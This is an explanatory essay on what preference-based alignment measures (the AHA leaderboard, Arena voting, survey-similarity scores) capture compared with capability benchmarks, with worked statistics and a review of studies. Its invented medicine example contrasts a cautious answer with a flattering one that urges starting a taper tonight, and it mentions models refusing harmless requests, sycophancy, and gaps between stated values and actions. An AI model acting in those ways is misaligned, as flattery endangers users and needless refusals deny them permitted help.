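# What measures of alignment with human preferences capture, compared with capability benchmarks

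## What do preference measures and capability benchmarks each claim to measure?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers, researchers and buyers compare these models by their scores on evaluations. A capability benchmark is a set of tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A preference measure scores a model by people's ratings or votes, or by how closely its answers match answers that someone has chosen as good.

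Preference measures are often presented as measures of alignment, the degree to which a model acts in line with people's intentions and interests. Capability benchmarks are presented as measures of an ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Both claims go beyond what the scores directly measure.

### How an evaluation produces a score

Evaluators collect a set of prompts, run the model on them, score each output by a rule, and combine the scores into one number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides this process into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's final answer and the answer key.

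Capability benchmarks score models on checkable results, such as whether a number matches the answer key, a program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts a proof. Preference measures rely on judgements instead. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The AHA leaderboard ranks models by their agreement with a reference set, meaning the answers, people or models its maker treats as the standard.

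Preference measures and capability benchmarks overlap in how they are scored. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, but 17.1% used an AI judge (a language model that grades answers in place of a person) and 13.0% used human ratings, with some benchmarks mixing methods. People also write answer keys, and sometimes get them wrong. A useful way to distinguish the two is to ask whether a competent stranger could recheck a mark without asking anybody what they like.

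Developers also use preference judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a model that can follow a user's questions, ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from training on verifiable rewards, where a checkable result supplies the signal, and warns that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states that the procedure fitted the models to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers,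 and not to human values in any broader sense.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a user tells two chatbots that they have taken a prescribed medicine for a year and feel well, and asks whether they can stop taking it. Patients should come off this medicine gradually.

Both answers explain that the dose should come down in steps. Answer A is short and a little stiff. It tells the user not to stop the medicine suddenly and asks them to call the prescriber before changing anything. Answer B is warmer. It congratulates the user, agrees that nobody should stay on a medicine they no longer need, and sets out a week-by-week plan that begins tonight. Its last line mentions that a doctor might also help.

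| What settles the mark | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark: the answer states that the dose should come down in steps | Correct | Correct |
| Public vote: visitors pick the answer they prefer | Loses, say 40 to 60 | Wins |
| Match with a reference set written by hospital pharmacists | Close | Distant |
| Match with a reference set written by people who distrust long-term medication | Distant | Close |

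The marks are invented but plausible, and the measures can disagree without anyone making a mistake. The tie on the benchmark accurately reflects what the two models know. The vote captures how an answer reads to a person, which the benchmark misses, but people vote before anyone has acted on the answer by changing a dose. The match with a reference set depends on who wrote the reference. No row measures which answer would leave the patient in better health six months later, although that is what the patient would most want to know.

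### Ability and propensity

The model that wrote Answer B may be able to write Answer A, but it doesn't tend to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

The difference has a mathematical form. Item response theory, the standard statistical treatment of examinations, models the chance that a test-taker with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b as

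P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for propensities, because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. They multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

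Here θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the limits between which it helps with the task, and A scales the peak of the resulting hill-shaped curve to 1. If U goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

One of their examples offers a system $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average value, $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average, and a slightly timid one takes the certain $10, though both may calculate the averages correctly. Deference to the user works the same way in the medicine case. A model with too little deference lectures the user or refuses to discuss the matter, while one with too much writes a plan that begins tonight. Teaching the model more pharmacology need not change how much it defers.

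To test the idea, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that ability would not decide the result. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and ability together predicted behaviour better than either alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies through prompts, the experiment is stronger evidence that propensities can be measured than that they vary this much between ordinary products. The gain from combining propensity with ability also depends on the task. Romero and colleagues report that the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge mattered on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, but many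 other combinations of tendency and task show no effect.

### Preference and interest

A vote reflects both ability and propensity. It also records a preference, which is not the same as what is good for the voter. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system might align with, and they all differ in the patient's case. The instruction is to say whether stopping the medicine is all right. The intention is to stop taking it without falling ill. The revealed preference is whatever the patient's behaviour shows, such as a vote for Answer B. The informed preference is what the patient would choose if they were rational and knew the facts. The patient's interest is what is objectively good for them, whether or not they want it. Values concern what the system morally ought to do.

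Gabriel gives three reasons for not treating revealed preferences as authoritative. People want things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction, or too little concern for the future. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how other people should live. And people who are used to having little ask for less than they otherwise would.

Interests are also a difficult standard to use. Nobody can observe them directly, and a model that acted on its own estimate of them could meddle in decisions that adults are entitled to make, such as stopping a medicine against advice. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for well-being, proposes a compromise in which the user picks the model's role, and the model may disagree but must give reasons and can be overruled. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence. It argues that people construct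 preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for these but should not be the target.

Much of the research literature on value alignment does not distinguish values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% did not define values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample leans towards highly cited papers published up to 2024, so it represents the field's influential work better than its newest work.

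### From a score to a claim

Educational testers often explain what a score means as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), a paper on English-language examinations, takes this method from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The method also suits alignment scores well.

*The vote reflects a preference.* This holds only if the voter read both answers and chose between them on their merits. Lambert points out that how an interface displays the options changes what people choose, and that their preferences shift as they label many examples in a row. When a reference set replaces the vote, the corresponding assumption is that a close match reflects agreement on substance, not wording.

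*The preference reflects an interest.* Preference measures assume that the answer people like is the one that does them good. Experiments can partly test this. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 users worked through questions with the help of model-written plans, and the plans they preferred were not reliably the ones that helped. Measures that use a reference set assume that whoever chose the answers chose well on other people's behalf.

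Using voters' preferences to claim that a model is aligned assumes that the sampled answers reflect how the model behaves elsewhere. Voters see a few replies to the prompts they happen to type. The claim also covers how the model responds forty messages into a conversation with someone in distress, and what it does when it has access to somebody's email and no one is watching.

A capability benchmark relies on a shorter chain of two assumptions, that the test score reflects an ability and that the ability produces useful work. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark, because the ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. The first assumption fails if, say, the model saw the questions during training.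 The second fails if the job requires something the test left out, such as a propensity.

Researchers can test every step in the inference from a benchmark score to practical capability. For example, they can write new questions, or have the model work on tax returns and count the errors. Inferring what is in people's interest from what they prefer is harder because it also requires a view about what is good for a person, which collecting more votes can't provide.

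### What it takes for a measure to be valid

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier with tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They call these qualities constructs, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes this from two older kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its questions fairly sample the field it covers; a test of medical knowledge with no questions on coming off medicines would fall short. It has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an independent outcome that people care about, such as patients' later health. Construct validity matters when no such field or outcome is enough to define the quality. Alignment is a clear case, and Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks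 often try to measure contested notions such as harmlessness.

When no single standard can validate a test, Cronbach and Meehl look at the pattern of its correlations with other measures. They imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl add that the standard itself may be poor. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but now trust thermometers more than touch. Human votes, which developers often use to check AI judges, may be a similarly provisional standard.

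*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a procedure for checking what a test measures. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same quality, preferably ones that use different methods. Two leaderboards may agree simply because both count votes. Discriminant validity means that the test does not merely track tests of some other quality. A classic failure is a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, while their correlations with subtests of general mental alertness in the same format were 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. These results gave no sign that the test measured a separate social ability. An alignment score that rose and fell with mathematics scores would raise the same doubt about whether it measured something separate from capability.

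Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states the modern form of this idea, that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores. Vote totals, for example, could be good evidence of which chatbot people will enjoy but bad evidence of which one to consult about a medicine.

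Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, therefore ask anyone who interprets a score as a measure of alignment to define the construct and give evidence for that interpretation. They did this for their own 13-question scale, which they developed with 607 people and tested on another 259. They chose to measure perceived alignment, which is whether users feel that a system understands and acts on what matters to them, because users can judge a system only by the behaviour they see. The patient who received Answer B might give it top marks, and the scale would still be measuring perception correctly.

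## What does similarity to a reference set of answers show?

In the medicine example, comparing the same pair of answers with two reference sets led to opposite verdicts. The AHA (AI–Human Alignment) leaderboard is useful for working out what a match with a reference set can still show, because its maker explains each step and openly acknowledges the weak ones.

### The AHA leaderboard

Emin Temiz, who builds language models, published the *AHA Leaderboard* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. Temiz complains that other automated leaderboards measure skills such as mathematics and coding, although "most people's problems are not related to sheer intelligence". Temiz also criticizes Arena, arguing that public opinion is not always the best guide and that voters may never ask a critical question. The AHA leaderboard is meant to rank models by how beneficial their answers are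 on subjects such as health, nutrition, faith and bitcoin.

Temiz keeps a list of about 1,000 questions. Most are controversial, and most call for an answer that starts with yes or no. One is whether it would be acceptable to say a racial slur to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answers every question in a fresh conversation, after an instruction telling it that it is a brave bot and not afraid of the truth.

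The reference set consists of other language models, which Temiz calls ground truth. Satoshi 7B contains a lot of information about bitcoin, and Temiz uses it for health questions too, noting that "Bitcoiners care about their health it seems." Temiz trained another model only on posts from the social network Nostr, believing that truth-seeking people are joining it. The Neo models come from Mike Adams, whose training material covers health and herbs. Temiz and a few friends make PickaBrain, choosing what they consider the best sources of wisdom.

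Two more language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, then judge whether each answer matches the ground truth, and Temiz averages their judgments. *The AHA Indicator*, a forerunner from February 2025, scored a match as +1 and a mismatch as −1.

In *Benchmarking Human Alignment of Grok 3* (2025), Temiz reported scores of 50, 44 and 42 for three successive versions of xAI's Grok, and took the decline as a sign that human alignment was getting worse. Grok 3 did better than Grok 2 on health, nutrition and fasting but worse on misinformation and faith. On the slur question, Grok 2's answer was no and Grok 3's was yes, which Temiz counted in Grok 3's favor.

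Temiz concedes that the leaderboard is "somewhat subjective", hopes to replace the home-made reference models as better ones appear, and tells readers to do their own research. More boldly, the *AHA Leaderboard* describes its scores as orthogonal (statistically unrelated) to other rankings and to the advance of AI. The evidence is informal. An old model, Yi 1.5, scores high, and Temiz sees no link between score and model size. Elsewhere Temiz says that models generally tend to become less aligned as they get smarter, which would be a negative relation rather than none.

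If the scores are unrelated to skill, they have the discriminant validity that Campbell and Fiske asked for, but so would scores from a reference set made by tossing a coin for each question. The scores would still need convergent validity, which Campbell and Fiske also asked for and which here means some agreement with another measure of what benefits people.

### Reversing the reference

If every answer is a plain yes or no, a model that agrees with the reference set on a share s of the questions would agree on 1 − s with a set written by someone who holds the opposite opinion on every question. Three models that scored 60%, 50% and 35% against the first set would score 40%, 50% and 65% against the second, reversing their ranking. On the +1/−1 scale, the average mark is 2s − 1, and reversing the reference changes its sign. Grok's decline would become steady progress. Real answers are sometimes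 hedged and may then match neither set, so an actual reversal would be less exact.

Checks internal to the leaderboard can't distinguish the two references. Temiz found that Gemma 3 gave very similar results to Llama 3.1 when used as a second judge. That is reassuring about the matching, since AI judges have biases of their own, but two judges can agree that an answer matches a bad standard.

A capability benchmark made of yes/no questions has the same formal weakness, since reversing the answer key of a mathematics test would also reverse the ranking. But anyone who doubts the mathematics key can check it by redoing the calculations, and there is no comparable way to check the answer to a question about faith.

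Few people would reverse every reference answer, but changing only some of them can also change a model's score. If two reference sets differ on a share d of the questions, swapping one for the other can change the score by at most d, because the remaining questions are scored the same either way. Questions that nearly everyone answers alike keep d small. Temiz is gradually removing those questions to bring out differences between models, which also makes the scores depend more on who supplied the reference.

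### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can also be high for no interesting reason. If the reference says yes to 70% of the questions, a model that always says yes scores 70% without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own proportion of yeses but answered independently. For the model that always says yes, it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The observed agreement is also 0.7, so κ = 0. A model that says yes half the time and also agrees with the reference on 70% of the questions has an expected agreement of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, which gives κ = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The two models have the same raw score, but only the second one's answers vary with the reference. The +1/−1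 scale of *The AHA Indicator* correctly gives a coin-tosser an average of zero, but it would give the model that always says yes an average of +0.4.

Kappa does nothing about the choice of reference. Reverse the reference, and the second model's kappa goes from 0.4 to −0.4.

### Where a reference set could get its authority

Something outside the score has to justify the reference, such as expertise. The hospital pharmacists in the medicine example have training and experience that bear directly on how to come off a medicine. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, also relies on expertise, grading answers to health questions against written criteria from physicians. Another doctor can read those criteria and object to a particular one, whereas a ground-truth model provides only its answers. But expertise can't justify a reference for questions that aren't technical, such as whether employers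 should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

For such questions, a representative sample of the public is a better reference set, though still a limited one. It can show that a model answers as Americans do, but not whether Americans are right. If people disagree about the answers but agree on how to decide, using that procedure could help. Temiz has suggested a council of curators to choose whose content deserves more weight. Its authority would depend on who appointed it and on whether the people it passed over had accepted the arrangement beforehand.

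Verified outcomes, where they exist, are the most convincing basis for a reference answer. Researchers could follow patients who tapered a medicine and patients who stopped at once, and write the reference answer from what happened to them. Many AHA questions on health, nutrition and herbs could in principle be tested this way. The leaderboard's reference is currently based almost entirely on Temiz's judgement.

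### Surveys of real populations

Two papers from 2023 built the reference from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and compared nine language models with the US public and with 60 groups within it. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each option as its next word. They defined alignment as

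A = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)],

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Shifting everyone by one option costs 1. Suppose a question runs from "a great deal" to "not at all" in four steps and everybody in the survey picks the first. A model that always picks the second option scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

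Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries, with 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Their similarity is

S = average over questions of [1 − JS(P, Q)],

where P and Q are the model's and the country's shares for each option and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With M for the average of P and Q, its square is ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M). It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. It ignores the order of the options, so the two models in the previous paragraph would both score 0.

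Neither paper found a model that represented everyone's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues report that the answers of all 60 groups were closer to those of the overall public than any model's were. Most models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked it to answer as a Russian would, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, though only about 31% of Russians say so. When they asked the questions in Russian, its answers were not closest to those of Russians.

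A model can also get a high survey score without understanding the questions. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options. A model that spreads its answers evenly, as if it had not understood the question, scores 0.83 on the Wasserstein measure, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. This may help explain why, in Santurkar and colleagues' study, OpenAI's ada, a small early model, scored 0.82 against political moderates, while text-davinci-003, a far more capable model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, scored 0.71. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country were near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose people also answer near the middle would therefore look well represented, whatever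 the model knew about it.

A close match is also not always what people should want from an assistant. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can align with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that matching a group with racist views would not be an achievement. They offered their measure as a probe and warned against optimising it indiscriminately as a benchmark.

How an assistant should give advice when the public is divided is still an open question. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and had ten people choose between them. They then classified the free-form advice of 25 models by which action it favored. When the ten people were evenly split, a single model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average, and models from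 different companies agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues worry that millions of people will be nudged toward the same choices whichever assistant they use, though they do not say that an assistant should choose at random to imitate the public.

When at least eight of the ten raters agreed, even some of the best models leaned the other way in 15–20% of cases. For example, all ten raters would check their savings before booking a trip to Iceland, even if they missed a five-minute flash sale, but Grok 4 said to book. In another case, eight of the ten would immediately confront a colleague who was spreading lies about them, but Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go. The comparison shows that the model's advice differs from what most raters would do, but it can't show which choice would have turned out better.

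### Do the answers survive a change of format?

Using a similarity score assumes that the model has a settled answer to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* by giving five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and changing only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with the words. The shifts often exceeded 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries. Listing "not at all important" first could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical gap between two countries' opinions.

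Less direct questions did not give more stable results. Khan and colleagues had models choose between versions of a job applicant's cover letter that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating greatly changed the models' apparent preference between long-term and short-term thinking (an effect of 0.77 by their measure) but barely changed their apparent preference about hierarchy (0.015).

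Their best-known experiment concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. They conclude that the ranking came largely from the format. Their result is a good reason to be cautious about calling such a ranking a deep bias, but it doesn't prove that the model is impartial. Developers train assistants to decline offensive comparisons, so a model may choose the neutral option when it is available but still favor some countries when it must choose.

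Scoring choices matter as much as the wording. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared four small open models with World Values Survey respondents. One was a Mistral model, which he had reason before answering. When he sampled many answers, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When he took only the most probable continuation, the difference was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Although the sampled answers were close to the American averages, they did not reproduce the links between people's opinions. For example, someone who wants a larger role for religion is more likely to hold certain views about motherhood. The pattern of these links in the model's answers differed from the American pattern by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while no two human populations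 differed by more than 0.95.

In the *AHA Leaderboard*, Temiz sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the same prompt always produces the same words, and argues that the models' answers therefore "reflect their beliefs". Repeating an identical prompt tests only whether the software is deterministic, but a belief should also stay the same when the question is rephrased. The instruction to be brave may also affect the answers, since *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which telling a model to take a clear stance changed the option it chose.

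*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, notes that a model's most probable first word often doesn't match the answer it goes on to write. This casts some doubt on how the 2023 survey papers measured models' opinions. Temiz avoids this problem by letting models answer in sentences. The 2026 paper also notes that correcting for the order and labels of the options moves models' answers towards an even spread, which can earn a high Wasserstein score.

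Researchers can partly correct for unstable answers. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled answer options, and report that their findings held. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that answers could change with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation". It replaced each survey question with 6 to 20 paraphrases and pooled the answers, which made the results steadier. Pooling gives a better estimate of a model's average answer, but it doesn't give the model a firm opinion when its answers to the paraphrases show that it has none.

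### Stated values and actions

Temiz wanted to add a section on AI safety that would ask models about their aspirations to conquer the world, but admitted that questions alone may not detect integrity. Later that spring, Temiz converted AHA scores into a probability of doom. A score of 50 meant a 10% chance and a score of 20 meant a 50% chance, so the average of just under 43 for three recent models corresponded to about 20%. The conversion assumes that a model's answers on contested subjects indicate how it will act.

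Early tests gave little support to that assumption. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by what two models said they preferred and again by what they chose in concrete dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models whether they endorsed each of 56 values in settings such as health in Nigeria, then had them pick between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Agreement between the models' stated values and their choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

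Part of this gap again comes from the format. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 16-value comparison on 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference" when stating their values. Dropping those answers left only the comparisons on which a model took a side. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this raised the correlation between its stated values and its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so a firm stated preference can be informative about what a model chooses when it has to. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, as an assistant usually can in ordinary use, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

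The gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour persists even when the questionnaire is written for chatbots rather than borrowed from human psychology. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were highly consistent. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. AI judges' ratings of the same behaviour correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, so the traits were detectable in the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Self-descriptions matched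 human ratings best for verbosity, at 0.40, but they barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

Contreras also warns about using one model to check another's words. On a trait close to general helpfulness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. The difference is only suggestive because the sample had 25 models.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as flipping cards carefully in a particular gambling game, rather than broad traits like conscientiousness, which predict particular acts poorly even in people. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, intentions and related attitudes predicted behaviour on three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40, close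 to the figure for humans. These correlations describe how one model's answers and behaviour vary together as its settings change. They do not show that a questionnaire would rank different models correctly, as a leaderboard must, which is what Contreras tested.

For most models, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour weakened when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The link held up best where behaviour was stable across conversations, as with stereotyped associations, but there, models that professed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. For sycophancy, or going along with what others say, the link collapsed. Kocielnik and colleagues think the earlier agreement arose because the model could still see its questionnaire answers, which would be absent when, for example, a patient starts a new conversation to ask whether to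 stop a medicine.

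## How do votes become one score, and whose preferences does it represent?

Arena needs no reference set because its visitors ask their own questions and judge the answers. Its ranking depends on who visits, what they ask and how Arena combines their votes, rather than on one person's idea of a good answer, which is the basis of the AHA leaderboard.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and can keep chatting before deciding. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws two new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased versions that developers are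 testing.

On 22 November, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, which also covers images, video and web development, had collected more than 82 million votes by mid-year.

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength S, and the odds that A beats B equal the ratio of their strengths. Arena puts strength on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings, so that R = 400 log₁₀ S plus a constant. The odds are then

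S_A / S_B = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400),

and converting odds into a probability gives

P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, its odds of winning are 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to 1, so it wins 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The ratings are the values that make the recorded votes most probable, found by computer search. This puts all the models on the same scale, even those that were never compared directly.

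The differences at the top of the board are small. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 1,527 points, seven more than the second-place model, which means it would win 51% of comparisons between the two. The fifteenth-place model was 34 points behind the leader and would still win about 45% of comparisons against it. Arena can also adjust ratings for the style of answers and, since July 2026, for their factual accuracy. With these adjustments, the formula no longer gives the plain win rate.

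Each rating has a confidence interval, and since November 2025 Arena has also shown the range of ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is its best rank plus the number of models whose intervals overlap its own. If three models' intervals lie entirely above a model's interval and six others overlap it, the model's true rank could be anywhere from 4 to 10.

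These intervals account for chance variation in which votes Arena happened to collect. Ten times as many votes from the same crowd would cut their width to about a third, but would not make the crowd more like the general population or its prompts more like a patient's. The intervals also don't show whether one rating per model describes the votes well. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, calculated them by a method that still works when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The interval then surrounds the rating that fits the votes best, even if no single rating fits them well.

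### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

Giving each model a single rating requires a strong assumption. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must beat C 76% of the time, whether or not anyone has compared A and C. This rule follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

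The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners compare them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. When either recording is compared with a different kind of music, the choice depends on taste. In a later version of the example, people choose between a car and a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that differs from the red one only in color. The blue bus should take passengers mostly from the red bus, but under the axiom it would take them from the car and the red bus in proportion to how many people had chosen each.

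Language models come in families of near-copies, so Arena is a good place to look for this effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They classified every pair of models by how closely the two were related, without looking at the votes, and then fitted

log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B),

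with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models. If one score per model were enough, k would be 1 for relatives too.

| Relation | Example | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Generations from one company | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

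A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes in which people picked a winner, but the two models' results against other opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. On the rating scale, 64.7% is a lead of about 105 points, and 60.3% is a lead of about 73.

The violation is larger when the relation is closer, as Debreu's argument predicts. The figure for versions is less certain than the others because it is based on only 17 pairs and falls to 1.21 when the calculation includes tied votes. A newer set of 135,634 votes shows an effect in the same direction, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, but the set is too small to establish the size of the effect.

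Correcting for this error hardly changes the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 points or three ranks, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a developer testing whether a new version of a model beats the old one, because the two are near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would estimate the new one's win rate to within three percentage points, but that votes against other models would leave an error no matter how many were collected.

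Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the rule for pairs but not the bus example. To test the latter, Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose among three answers. When they replaced an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two, the odds of the judges choosing the uncopied answer over the copied one rose by about 10%. Much of this rise may have come from pooling different prompts, because the shift within individual prompts averaged only about 3%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

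### One rating for many kinds of prompt

A model's rating also depends on what visitors ask, so two models can swap ranks without either one changing. If model A beats model B on 70% of programming prompts and 45% of all others, A wins 52.5% of the time when programming makes up 30% of the prompts. When programming makes up 10%, A wins 47.5% of the time and ranks below B.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 135,634 votes in the newer dataset, collected from April to July 2025, into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader ones. Programming and AI accounted for about 30% of prompts. Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported that the largest of their 600 topics held only 1% of prompts and took this as a sign of diversity, but many small topics can belong to the same subject. The share also depends on how researchers define the categories. *The Value of Personalization in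 Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used the same data plus an earlier release and classified only 13% of English prompts as coding.

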